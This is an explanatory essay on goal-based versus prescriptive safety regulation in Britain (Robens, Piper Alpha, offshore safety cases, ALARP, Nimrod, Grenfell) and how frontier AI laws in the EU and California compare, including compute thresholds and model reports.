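# Goal-based and prescriptive safety regulation, and what they mean for frontier AI law

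## What goal-based and prescriptive mean, and how Britain came to prefer goals

Safety regulation requires companies to protect workers and the public from the dangers their activities create. Legislators have two basic ways of writing it. A prescriptive rule specifies the precaution a company must take, such as fencing a machine or sinking a second mineshaft. A goal-based duty, also called "goal-setting" in British texts, states the safety result and lets the company choose how to achieve it. Most safety law contains some of each. Britain relied mainly on prescriptive rules from the nineteenth century until the 1970s, when it switched to goal-based duties for ordinary workplaces. It did the same for offshore oil and gas after a platform exploded in 1988. Legislators now face a similar choice over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

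### One hazard, four kinds of duty

To protect an offshore oil platform from fire, the law could order the operator to install a specific model of pump in a specific place. This is a prescriptive rule, and an inspector can check compliance by looking.

The law could instead require that the refuge, the protected space where the crew gathers in an emergency, stay habitable for a stated time while the platform burns. This duty is goal-based but measurable, because a test or calculation can settle whether the operator has met it. The operator may meet it with thicker walls, better dampers or less fuel near the living quarters. Real offshore law has a similar requirement. A refuge must have a defined performance standard for surviving a major accident, including the smoke and gas that would seep in, according to *Modelling smoke and gas ingress into offshore temporary refuges*, a report from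 the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator.

A management-based requirement obliges the operator to have a plan for managing fire risk and to follow it, without specifying the pump or the time. An inspector can confirm that the plan exists and that the crew follows it, but following a bad plan may still satisfy the law. British regulators saw this problem early. When a 1974 Act made employers write down a safety policy, officials at first refused to supply a template, according to *Unravelling the maze* (Myers, 2022), which is written from the viewpoint of former HSE staff. They thought the value lay in employers thinking the policy through, and they expected a template to produce cut-and-paste paperwork.

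The broadest requirement is a duty to reduce fire risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning that further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. This duty covers fires that no legislator foresaw, but nobody can see at a glance whether the operator has complied. Someone has to weigh the risk against the cost of reducing it, and someone else has to decide whether to accept that assessment.

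### Three questions inside one word

Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the inquiry into the 1988 disaster, disliked how loosely people used the word "prescriptive". In his lecture *The Development of Safety Legislation* (1996), he pointed out that every legal requirement prescribes something. People who call a law prescriptive may be referring to what it specifies, how precisely it does so, or how much the company has to prove.

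A law can specify means, a process or a result. Cullen separated law that is "prescriptive in process", which sets out the steps for finding hazards and choosing precautions, from law that is "prescriptive in outcome", which spells out the precautions themselves. "Outcome" here means the precaution chosen, such as a pump, rather than the safety of the platform. He had little objection to prescribed process, which he thought could help employers work out what a general duty required of them. He worried more about prescribed precautions, because they could take away the responsibility that the duty holder (the company or person under the duty) ought to exercise.

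Precision is a separate matter, which law and economics treats as the choice between rules and standards. A speed limit is a rule, while a duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard. *Rules versus Standards* (1992), by the legal economist Louis Kaplow, treats the difference as one of timing. The lawmaker settles the content of a rule before anyone acts, while a court or regulator settles the content of a standard afterwards. In the meantime, people have to guess what the standard requires or pay for advice. Suppose settling the content in advance costs an extra amount C, but saves s each time a company takes advice or a court decides a case. The rule is then cheaper overall once the number of such occasions exceeds C divided by s. Frequent, similar situations therefore favour rules, while rare or varied ones favour standards. Fast change also counts against rules, since the lawmaker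 has to pay again for each revision.

Two of Cullen's examples fit this well. In 1862 the beam of a pumping engine broke at Hartley Colliery in Northumberland and blocked the only shaft, and 204 miners suffocated. Two years later new legislation required at least two outlets for every seam. All mines share that hazard and the remedy does not go out of date, so a precise rule was plainly right. The 1974 explosion at the Flixborough chemical plant came from a badly designed modification specific to that plant. A rule against that modification would have prevented very little, because the next accident would have had another cause. Britain responded a decade later by requiring operators of major chemical sites to identify their own hazards and show how they controlled them.

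A rule can be precise or vague whether it specifies a result or a means. The requirement that a refuge last a stated time specifies a precise result. Cullen complained about a 1992 regulation that obliged employers to provide a "suitable" seat for work that people can do sitting, with a suitable footrest where necessary. That regulation specifies the means but leaves the standard vague.

Safety laws also differ in who must prove what, and when. In an ordinary prosecution, the state proves the offence after the event. A duty qualified by "so far as is reasonably practicable" shifts part of that burden to the defendant. In *Nimmo v Alexander Cowan & Sons* (1967), an injury claim, the House of Lords held that once a worker had shown a workplace to be unsafe, the employer had to prove that it had done everything reasonably practicable. Cullen noted that courts take the same approach to prosecutions.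 But the employer still proves this in court, often after somebody has been hurt. A licence or a safety case can require the company to satisfy an official before it operates at all. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. Prescriptive laws can require advance proof as well as goal-based ones; a regulator could demand proof in advance that a pump is the model named in the rules. A law can also be thoroughly goal-based and let companies operate without showing anything until something goes wrong, as Britain's 1974 reform largely did.

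### What Robens found

In May 1970 the employment secretary, Barbara Castle, appointed a committee under Lord Robens, a former Labour minister who had gone on to chair the National Coal Board. Accidents at work were then killing about 1,000 people a year in Britain and injuring half a million. The yearly death rate in factories had fallen from 17.5 per 100,000 workers in the first decade of the century to 4.5 in the 1960s. But in *Safety and Health at Work*, Lord Robens and colleagues (1972) found no clear trend in deaths within the 1960s, and they suspected that the old methods had reached a plateau.

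The committee first complained that there was too much law. Nine groups of statutes and nearly 500 sets of subordinate rules covered factories, mines, farms, explosives and so on, yet about five million people worked in places that none of these laws covered. The committee thought that so much law led managers and workers to see safety as a matter of detailed rules that outsiders imposed and inspectors enforced. It blamed accidents above all on "apathy", and believed the system made it worse.

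The law was also slow to change. In the years before the report, a new factory regulation took an average of five years to go from first draft to enactment, and one took fifteen. Old regulations were just as hard to remove. In 1972 Britain still had special rules for making felt hats (1902) and for cutting files by hand (1903), and its rules for chemical works dated from 1922, before the modern petrochemical industry existed.

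Finally, the committee argued that the rules dealt with physical things, such as guards, lighting and ventilation, and neglected training, supervision and the organisation of work. Its best-known figure was that "perhaps only one in six" accidents involved a breach of a specific regulation. The share was similar in a 1966 survey, in which inspectors watched 140 construction sites for six months and attributed only 50 of the 270 reportable accidents (19%) to clear breaches. They thought extra regulations would not have helped with most of the others, which came from working habits, untidy sites and human error.

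People who repeat the one-in-six figure often read too much into it. The committee gave it second-hand, with a "perhaps", and applied it only to "common accidents", such as falls, dropped objects and injuries from lifting or hand tools. These made up about four-fifths of reported factory accidents. Even *Why Robens?* (Ashton, 2022), a careful retrospective, applies the figure to all reported factory accidents. The figure is also subject to a selection effect. If rules about guarding machines work, the injuries they prevent never enter the statistics, which leaves accidents such as falls and dropped boxes. The committee more or less acknowledged this when it quoted the Chief Inspector of Factories, who believed that guards and similar measures were already preventing most of the accidents that physical measures could readily prevent. It also reported a striking success for one set of specific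 rules, the 1965 power press regulations. Reported accidents at those machines fell from 503 in 1964 to 159 in 1971. So the evidence supports only the conclusion that more rules of the same type would have added little safety, not that the existing rules were useless.

The Robens Report therefore recommended that regulations state objectives where practicable, and that methods go into separate documents that officials could revise quickly. The Asbestos Regulations of 1969 already worked this way. They forbade exposing workers to dangerous amounts of dust, and a technical note from the inspectors supplied the numbers. The committee also suggested a test for choosing between a binding regulation and a voluntary code, close to the one Kaplow proposed twenty years later. The choice would depend on whether the problem and its remedy could be described precisely, and whether either was likely to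 change.

### The 1974 Act and its critics

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 turned most of this into law, in three tiers. The top tier consists of a few general duties. Section 2 requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of its staff "so far as is reasonably practicable", and section 3 gives similar protection to the public and to other firms' workers. Section 2 also contains the management-based requirement to keep a written safety policy. The second tier consists of regulations for particular hazards, and the third of approved codes of practice.

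The codes partly ease the trade-off between precision and flexibility. A code does not bind anyone directly, but if a prosecutor proves that a company departed from the relevant code, the court presumes guilt unless the company shows that it complied with the law in some other way. A small firm that wants certainty can follow the code as if it were a rule, while a firm with a better method can use that method if it is ready to prove that it complies with the law.

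The system was messier in practice. Robens had hoped that industry would write many of the codes, but Cullen found that the new Health and Safety Commission had written almost all of them itself, after consultations that came to resemble those for regulations. A trade union official warned that "all the rules rise up a tier". European directives added more rules, often in more detail than British ministers wanted. In 1994, twenty years after the Act, 28 older Acts and 367 sets of regulations were still in force.

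The more serious criticism is that Robens trusted companies too far. The Trades Union Congress told the committee that it opposed replacing specific requirements with a general duty of care and wanted more inspectors and higher fines. *Accidents and Apathy*, Sirrs's 2015 history of the "Robens philosophy", collects the later criticisms. Patrick Kinnersly called the supposed common interest of employers and workers in safety "a dangerous myth". Robert Baldwin thought the committee's view of rules and enforcement "almost a starry-eyed one". Steve Tombs and David Whyte argued that the model fails as soon as one partner stops doing its part, for instance when budget cuts stop the regulator from enforcing the law. Some critics add that attributing accidents to "apathy" blames the injured. The choice of Robens as chairman did not help, because in 1966 a coal tip belonging to his own organisation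 had slid onto the Welsh village of Aberfan and killed 144 people, and the official inquiry had strongly criticised him.

The critics have a better case on enforcement than on their charge that the committee blamed the victim. As Sirrs notes, the committee held managers at least as responsible as workers, and it said that employers must examine their own attitudes first. On enforcement, the committee denied that it wanted "a slacker approach" and said that lighter rules would free inspectors to work on serious problems. That only works if there are enough inspectors, and they need more skill than before, because judging whether a company has done everything reasonably practicable is harder than checking that a machine has a guard. Yet the committee dismissed much more frequent inspection as impracticable because there were hundreds of thousands of workplaces. The enforcement criticism is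 an argument against setting goals without checking whether companies meet them, not for prescriptive rules.

### Piper Alpha and the offshore safety case

The Robens reforms left the older style of law in place in the North Sea, where offshore installations followed regulations under a 1971 Act. Roderick Allison, who then ran HSE's offshore division, called these regulations "highly prescriptive" in *Nearing The "Sunny Uplands" of Robens' Self Regulation* (1995).

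On 6 July 1988 an explosion in the gas compression module of Piper Alpha, a production platform that Occidental operated, started a chain of fires that destroyed the platform. The disaster killed 167 men. When the government published Cullen's inquiry report on 12 November 1990, the energy secretary, John Wakeham (1990), told the House of Commons that the underlying causes were failures of communication and weak management control. These failures included a breakdown of the permit-to-work system, the paperwork that controls who may work on which equipment. The same system had broken down in an earlier accident at Occidental. Wakeham's department had investigated that accident, and a court had fined the company.

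Inspectors visited Piper Alpha regularly and found deficiencies, and the state had even caught Occidental in breach once. But Cullen concluded that inspectors did too little to audit how the company managed safety. There were also few of them. The opposition's Frank Dobson told Wakeham that eight full-time field inspectors had covered 217 installations. The minister replied that the number of inspectors had doubled to 60 since 1980, and that recruitment was difficult. Because the law was prescriptive, the inspectorate thinly staffed and the platform badly run, we cannot isolate the effect of prescription from this case. The case does show that an official can inspect a platform's equipment and learn very little about whether its managers have maintenance under control.

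Cullen made 106 recommendations. The main one was that each operator should carry out a formal safety assessment of each installation and submit it to the regulator as a safety case. He wanted a single regulator, inside HSE, instead of the existing split between departments. He also wanted to replace most of the detailed offshore regulations with ones that set objectives, partly because he saw a danger under detailed rules that "compliance takes precedence over wider safety considerations" (quoted in Allison). The government accepted the whole report.

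*The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* carried out the central recommendation. They put the duty on the operator of a fixed installation and on the owner of a mobile one, such as a drilling rig, and required a separate case for every installation. According to Cullen's summary, the duty holder had to show that its management system was adequate to ensure compliance with safety law, that it had adequate arrangements for auditing that system, and that it had identified all major hazards, evaluated the risks and reduced them to the ALARP level. The regulations took effect on 31 May 1993. After a transitional period that ended on 30 November 1995, operating without an accepted case became unlawful, according to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). A 2015 version has since replaced them, according to Oil & Gas UK's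 *Environmental Component of the Safety Case*.

Acceptance is the regulator's decision that a safety case is adequate, and operation may not begin or continue without it. This requirement was the sharpest break with earlier practice. The onshore rules that followed Flixborough, in force since 1984, also made companies submit a document about major hazards. The regulator could keep asking for improvements, but it never formally approved the result. Tony Barrell, the first head of HSE's offshore division, defended the stricter offshore version in a 1992 conference paper, *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*. He wrote that the onshore reports only had to give certain information, while an offshore case had to demonstrate that the arrangements were adequate. He argued that it would make no sense to demand a demonstration and then decline to say whether it had succeeded. He also noted that offshore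 workers live beside the hazard, far from help, where a small fire can escalate quickly.

Cullen and the government both insisted that the operator, not the state, remained responsible for safety after its safety case was accepted. But acceptance gave the operator's promises legal force, so an operator that departs from the procedures in its case risks prosecution. Cullen described this arrangement as "self-regulation fenced with criminal sanctions". He was also clear that it was an exceptional form of control. The great majority of British workplaces have never needed an accepted safety case and only have to comply with the general duties and whatever regulations apply.

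Cullen also expected some detailed regulations to remain. He later said that a detailed rule is appropriate where the objective must be achieved and only one way of achieving it is acceptable. Regulations made in 1989 had already imposed a strict duty to fit emergency shutdown valves on the pipelines that feed a platform, and they stayed in force alongside the new regime. Cullen's report also called for a temporary refuge on every installation. During consultation, some companies concluded that if each operator was to design its own refuge, there should be no minimum standards and everything should be negotiable. Barrell rejected this conclusion. Each operator would decide what refuge suited its installation, but HSE would hold it to minimum standards.

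The regulator has to do a lot under a regime like this. The government promised to raise the annual budget for offshore safety from £13 million to £35 million within four years, and HSE planned to go from about 100 offshore staff to about 400. Allison said inspectors had been working through something close to a tick-list and now had to judge whether an operator's reasoning was sound. Meanwhile, new goal-setting regulations were replacing more than 80% of the old prescriptive offshore law. One set, in 1995, required operators to take "appropriate measures" to protect people from fire and explosion, and an approved code of practice filled in the detail. Managers interviewed for HSE's evaluation were already uneasy about this. The drawback they feared most often was a return to prescription, and they usually had those fire regulations and the code in mind.

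## What a safety case must show, and how it can fail

The hardest thing for an operator to show in a safety case is that it has reduced risk to the ALARP level. The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a compensation claim over a miner's death. The Court of Appeal said that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the "sacrifice" (in money, time or trouble) needed to avert it. The owner may leave out a precaution only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

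The ALARP test differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which a company adopts a measure only if the benefits exceed the costs. Under ALARP, the company may have to spend more than the benefit is worth. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its own staff, gives two extreme cases: £1 million is obviously too much to spend on saving five workers from bruised knees, but obviously not too much to spend on preventing an explosion that could kill 150 people.

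In prosecutions, section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires an accused employer to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. In February 1975 an MP asked the government to move this burden of proof to the prosecution. The minister, Harold Walker, refused, saying that defendants would already have considered what precautions were practicable because their duty required it (Hansard, 1975).

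### The tolerability limits

Some risks are unacceptable whatever it costs to reduce them, and others are too low to need a regulator's attention. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) gives rough figures for both boundaries. A yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 is unacceptable for almost any group of workers. For members of the public who have a risk imposed on them, the limit is 1 in 10,000. Below 1 in a million, for either group, HSE regards the risk as "broadly acceptable" and would not usually press for further reductions. Between these boundaries, people will tolerate a risk for its benefits, provided it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

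HSE calls these figures guidelines and concedes that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the death rate in mining and quarrying, which included offshore oil and gas, was about 1 in 14,600 a year, far below the limit for workers. A single platform can be more dangerous than the industry average, but in most cases the ALARP test demands more than the upper limit does.

Limits on individual risk also don't account for how many people a single accident could kill. A chemical plant might add very little to each neighbour's yearly risk and still be capable of killing hundreds of them at once. HSE therefore proposed a separate limit for a single major industrial site, under which the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people should be no more than 1 in 5,000 a year. It based this figure on a political decision about one place, the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, whose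 risk ministers had judged to be just tolerable after improvements.

### A worked sum

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose 100 workers each face a yearly risk of death of 1 in 2,000, and a new safety measure would cut this to 1 in 4,000 for 20 years. The reduction is 1 in 4,000 per worker per year:

100 workers × 20 years × 1/4,000 = 0.5 deaths averted

At £2 million per death, the benefit is worth £1 million. (HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* gives £2,264,000 for a fatal injury in 2025 prices, so £2 million is about right.) The company then multiplies the benefit by a "disproportion factor", the ratio of cost to benefit above which the cost is grossly disproportionate. With a factor of 3, the limit is £3 million, so the company must adopt the measure if it costs £2.5 million but need not if it costs £15 million.

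The £15 million measure fails even with a factor of 10. The result for the £2.5 million measure depends more on the assumptions. The company could refuse it if the factor were 2, or if the measure averted half as many deaths as the engineers estimated, which would lower the limit to £1.5 million. HSE also discounts future safety benefits at an effective rate of 1.5% a year, which reduces the £1 million benefit to about £860,000 and the limit to just under £2.6 million. HSE advises companies to vary their assumptions in this way, especially when they want to use the calculation to justify doing nothing more.

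Official guidance does not fix the factor. HSE says that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what makes a cost grossly disproportionate, and that it has no formula of its own. Its rules of thumb, which date from the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, are factors of up to 3 for workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covered major chemical sites and has since been withdrawn, assumed that the factor is at least 1 and rises with the risk, but said that how it rises was "still unclear".

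HSE does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as the whole argument, and a company cannot use one to justify doing less than established good practice. In most cases inspectors compare the company's precautions with recognised good practice and don't calculate costs and benefits. A company that wants to do something else must show that its method works at least as well. If a technology is too new to have any good practice, the company has to argue from first principles, and the numbers are least reliable in these cases.

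Even the word "gross" is now in dispute. In a 2011 Supreme Court case, *Baker v Quantum Clothing*, Lord Mance called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the statutory wording. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), an independent report the prime minister commissioned, found the case law inconsistent and recommended replacing the test with plain proportionality. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government was more cautious, promising to define "grossly disproportionate" in law for the nuclear industry by the end of 2026. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported that by September some of the related work on defining risk was more than 90 days late.

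### Taking a case apart

A safety case may run to hundreds of pages, but it should present an argument built from a few kinds of parts. A claim is a statement about the system that could turn out false. The context is the set of conditions under which the company makes the claim. The evidence consists of test results, calculations and records, and the argument explains why it supports the claim. Engineers call anything that would make the argument fail a "defeater".

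In the oil platform example, the main claim might be that the refuge will keep everyone inside alive for two hours during any fire on the platform. The context is that at most 80 people are on board and the lifeboats can take them all off within two hours. The argument is that fire could kill people in the refuge through heat, through smoke or by outlasting the shelter, so the operator has to rule out each one.

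| Supporting claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The walls keep out the heat for two hours | Furnace test on a sample wall panel | Contractors have since cut cable holes in the real walls |
| Smoke stays below a harmful level | Leak test with the dampers closed | The dampers stick open when the power fails |
| The fire runs out of fuel within two hours | Calculation from the oil and gas on board | A neighbouring platform keeps pumping into a shared pipeline |

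The cable holes mean that the furnace test, though not wrong, no longer describes the wall that people will shelter behind. The pumping makes the supporting claim itself false. Something similar happened at Piper Alpha, which burned while connected platforms kept producing. An operator that finds this defeater could fit a shutdown valve to the pipeline and add a claim about the valve, supported by test records. The argument can also fail even if every row of the table is true, because the operator left explosions off its list and one might breach the refuge before the fire starts.

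Companies often draw these arguments as diagrams. In Goal Structuring Notation, which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s, claims appear as "goals" in rectangles and evidence as "solutions" in circles, with separate shapes for context and for the reasoning that links them. Claims-Arguments-Evidence, which grew out of work at the London consultancy Adelard, uses the three types of element in its name. Both notations help readers spot unsupported claims, but they don't show whether the claims are true in practice, such as whether anyone has drilled through a wall that the argument relies on.

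### Arguing towards a known answer

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had drawn up the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some thirty years, and the work became a paperwork exercise. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". He concluded that a competent safety case would have found the fire hazard and prevented the loss.

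He wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", so that authors would start from what could go wrong. He also wanted them to be short and written by the people who run the equipment. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, saw a more fundamental problem. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that anyone whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and discount the rest. This confirmation bias affects even honest, careful engineers. She proposed having them try to show that the system is unsafe.

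Defenders of safety cases have adopted much of this. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), by the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, makes the search for defeaters part of building the case. This is a reasonable but partial reply to Leveson. A team that believes in its system may list only the defeaters it can answer, so someone outside the team also has to look for them.

The defence firm QinetiQ acted as independent adviser for the Nimrod, and Haddon-Cave found that it had failed to do the job properly. But the ministry was both the customer and the authority that had to be satisfied. In *Explaining "Safety Case"* (2012), the Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins counted a competent and independent regulator among the essential features of any safety case regime. Without such a regulator, a company can still write a plan, but nobody with the power to reject it will test it.

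The offshore regulator, HSE, did test the safety cases it received. By the end of March 1995, it had raised 13 issues that operators had to resolve before it would accept their safety cases, and another 575 that might have prevented acceptance. As a result, operators fitted new equipment and improved the fire protection of escape routes. But in the sample HSE analysed, only about 15% of the issues concerned management systems, the area in which Piper Alpha's operator had failed badly. Inspectors may have found engineering faults easier to identify on paper.

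A regulator like this is hard to staff. The UK government admits that pay for specialised nuclear regulators has not kept up with the skills they need. Inspectors can also challenge too much. When Hitachi-GE proposed a reactor design for Britain, some inspectors objected to the position of its spent fuel pool and cited a lifting limit from Sizewell B, a different kind of reactor. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, one alternative needed a ramp 230 metres long. The regulator eventually accepted the original design, after much delay and expense. The case shows how good practice at one plant can be treated as a rule for the next. But the Taskforce was looking for needless cost, so its examples don't show how often inspectors' objections caught real flaws.

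### Eight hundred pages

The most common complaint about offshore safety cases is that they have become the box-ticking they were meant to replace. In *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, Thompson and Taylor (2018), both consultants in the field, describe documents of 800 pages or more that are little use to anyone except regulators and safety specialists. They blame this partly on the growth in the number of regulations, from 17 in 1992 to 41 in 2015, and partly on the expectation that each document should contain everything a specialist assessor might check. For example, one schedule that operators have to address covers room temperatures, windows and lavatories.

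They propose a shorter document that points to databases for the detail, perhaps with a "light" version for the crew. They do not propose scrapping the regime. The government now wants much the same for nuclear safety cases, which it says companies should own and understand instead of leaving to consultancies. Haddon-Cave asked for this in 2009, so the problem is evidently not easy to fix. A company that fears its safety case will be rejected has good reason to add more material, and the Taskforce found that nuclear companies often do the extra work because they expect arguing with the regulator to take more effort.

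The length of a safety case does harm if it stops the crew from using the document. Workers can evidently find safety cases reassuring without knowing what they are. In a 1995 survey of 1,102 offshore workers, 72% said that the requirement for an accepted safety case made them more confident that someone was managing the risks. Yet almost a quarter thought a safety case was a set of instructions from HSE to the company, and more than a fifth thought HSE wrote it.

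### What the offshore evaluation measured

That survey was part of HSE's interim evaluation of the 1992 Regulations, which also covered managers, costs and risk estimates. Researchers from Aberdeen University estimated that compliance had cost the industry between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion by the end of 1995. Managers said they understood their main risks better and spent safety money more sensibly, but they could quantify very little of the benefit.

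HSE chose 13 installations whose safety cases contained enough numbers to compare. The safety cases predicted that the operators' planned improvements would cut deaths across all 13 from an estimated 4 a year to 1.19, a fall of 70%. These predictions assumed that the planned work would be done and would succeed. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the predicted fall. Because the 13 were chosen for their usable data, they may not represent the rest.

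HSE doubted that the Regulations alone had produced the reduction. Piper Alpha had frightened the whole industry, the government had ordered emergency shutdown valves in 1989, and companies were modernising for commercial reasons. Nine of the 21 companies in the management survey said the Regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems. Ten of the other twelve mostly credited Cullen's report. Some companies had also acted early because they could see the Regulations coming, so the "before" period probably includes part of their effect. Since the Regulations covered every installation in British waters at about the same time, there was no unaffected group to compare them with.

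Counting actual deaths would not solve this. In 1988, 167 people died in one night, so almost any later year looks better by comparison. Disasters are also too rare for a few quiet years to prove much. If a platform disaster happened once every 20 years on average, there would be a 61% chance of a decade without one even if safety did not improve. The evaluation is fair evidence that safety cases made companies look for hazards and fix some of them, but it does not show how many lives they saved.

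### Grenfell and the return of the safety case

British ministers nevertheless returned to safety cases after a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, killed 72 people in June 2017. The fire had spread up the outside through combustible cladding. The building regulations already contained a goal-based duty that external walls "adequately resist the spread of fire". The public inquiry under Sir Martin Moore-Bick found in 2019 that Grenfell's walls did not comply. Although the law had set the right goal, the refurbishment had been completed without anyone establishing that the walls met it.

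Dame Judith Hackitt, a former chair of HSE, reviewed the regulations for the government and recommended in 2018 that those responsible for tall residential buildings be required to make a safety case. The Building Safety Act 2022 put this into law in England for occupied buildings that are at least 18 metres or seven storeys high and contain at least two homes. The person mainly responsible for the building must assess the risks of spreading fire and structural failure, take all reasonable steps to control them, and set this out in a safety case report. The duty is weaker than the offshore one, because people can already be living in the building when the regulator examines the report.

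Hackitt wanted a system based on outcomes, so she did not recommend banning combustible cladding. Ministers announced a consultation on a ban the day she published her report, and the ban took effect in December 2018. With a few exemptions, it requires the materials in the external walls of new residential buildings over 18 metres, and in new work on existing ones, to meet one of the top two European fire classes. A developer cannot avoid the ban by arguing in a safety case that a particular combustible panel would be safe.

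## What frontier AI laws in Europe, the United States and Britain require

Most safety provisions in the EU AI Act and the American state laws on AI are not prescriptive, though critics often describe the laws that way. The laws are prescriptive in parts. They fix which companies they cover, what documents those companies must produce and how fast they must report an incident, but they seldom require a specific precaution. For frontier models, no law in force in Europe or the American states sets a level of risk that a developer may not exceed, so the developer chooses that level itself.

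Most of these laws rely on a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the duties apply. They also rely on a frontier framework, a document in which the developer states which severe risks it tests for, what level of risk it will not accept and what it does when a model nears that level. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes in *Toward a Federal Framework* and found that all nine called for such a document. The table sorts the main provisions, with Britain's offshore regime in the last row for comparison.

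| Provision | Trigger | Kind of duty | Who sets the acceptable risk | Who judges whether it is met | Acceptance before release? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, banned practices | Listed practices, such as social scoring | Prescriptive | The legislature | Regulators | No, banned outright | €35m or 7% of world turnover |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Listed uses, and AI in regulated products | Goal-based and management-based | The provider, guided by standards | Usually the provider, sometimes an outside body | Only where an outside body must certify | €15m or 3% of world turnover |
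| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Models above 10^25 operations, or designated by the Commission | Goal-based and management-based | The developer | The developer, then the Commission | No | €15m or 3% of world turnover |
| California's SB 53 | Model above 10^26 operations, developer's revenue above $500m | Management-based | The developer | The developer; the state can sue if it breaks its own framework | No | $1m per violation |
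| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | Model above 10^26 operations, costing over $100m | Goal-based | The courts | The courts, after the event | No | A share of the model's training cost |
| British offshore safety case | Every installation | Goal-based | The law, through ALARP | HSE | Yes | Criminal prosecution |

### Europe's high-risk systems

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, contains prescriptive rules. It bans some practices. It also requires at least two people to confirm a system's remote identification of someone, such as a face picked out of a crowd, before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Cullen would have called this requirement prescriptive in outcome, because the law specifies the precaution.

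The Act's main requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, are much looser. Article 9 requires the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) to run a risk management process until the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable", but gives no figure. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Both "acceptable" and "appropriate" raise the same problem as "suitable" in Cullen's seat example.

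European standards bodies are writing technical standards to fill the gap. A provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. It may use another method if it can show that the method meets them. The approved codes under Britain's 1974 Act work in much the same way. Work on the standards ran late, and legislators postponed the requirements to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. If most companies treat the standards as rules, as small firms often do with British codes, the AI Act will be more prescriptive in practice than its text suggests.

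### Europe's duties on the largest models

A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm across the EU, if its training took more than 10^25 operations (single steps of arithmetic). A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text would therefore need:

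6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

That is more than three times the European threshold but about a third of California's. According to CSIS, estimates by the research group Epoch AI as of May 2026 put three models above 10^26 and around fifteen between the two thresholds. Many developers keep their training compute secret, so the true numbers are probably higher.

Compute is only a rough guide to danger, and the EU allows exceptions to its threshold. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the European Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk.

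Article 55 requires the developer of a systemic-risk model to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and provide adequate cybersecurity. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, contains the detail. A developer that doesn't sign the Code must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

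Under that chapter, a developer first writes a frontier framework and gives it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It then identifies the risks of the particular model. Every signatory must look for other risks as well as considering these four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; loss of human control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. For each risk, the developer works out how the harm could happen, tests the model and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be.

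The developer then compares the results with its own risk acceptance criteria. For the four named risks, these criteria are tiers that it must define in measurable terms, mainly by what the model can do. A model might reach one tier if it could help a novice produce a known pathogen that they could not produce with a search engine. The developer must explain why the risk would be acceptable below that tier, and allow a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that fail. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must add safeguards, restrict the model or withhold it, and then assess the risk again before going ahead.

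Finally, the developer sends the AI Office a model report. The report must justify in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The developer must update it if it has reason to think the justification has been seriously undermined.

The Code also requires outside evaluators, but a developer can do without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer cannot find anyone qualified. Industry objected that even with these exceptions, the requirement went beyond the Act. CSIS reports that Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation, argued that companies should not "grade their own homework".

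The model report comes close to a safety case, because it contains a claim, evidence, an argument and something very like a list of defeaters. But the developer sets the standard its argument has to meet. The Code also has no equivalent of the ALARP test, so a developer whose model falls below its chosen risk tier does not have to reduce the risk further.

The developer also doesn't need the AI Office to accept the report before releasing the model. It must submit the report by the day the model goes on the market, and in some circumstances can send the full version up to 15 working days later. In this respect the Code resembles Britain's onshore regime after Flixborough more than the offshore one. An offshore platform cannot start work until officials have assessed its safety case, however long they take, but the public can already be using a model while officials assess its report.

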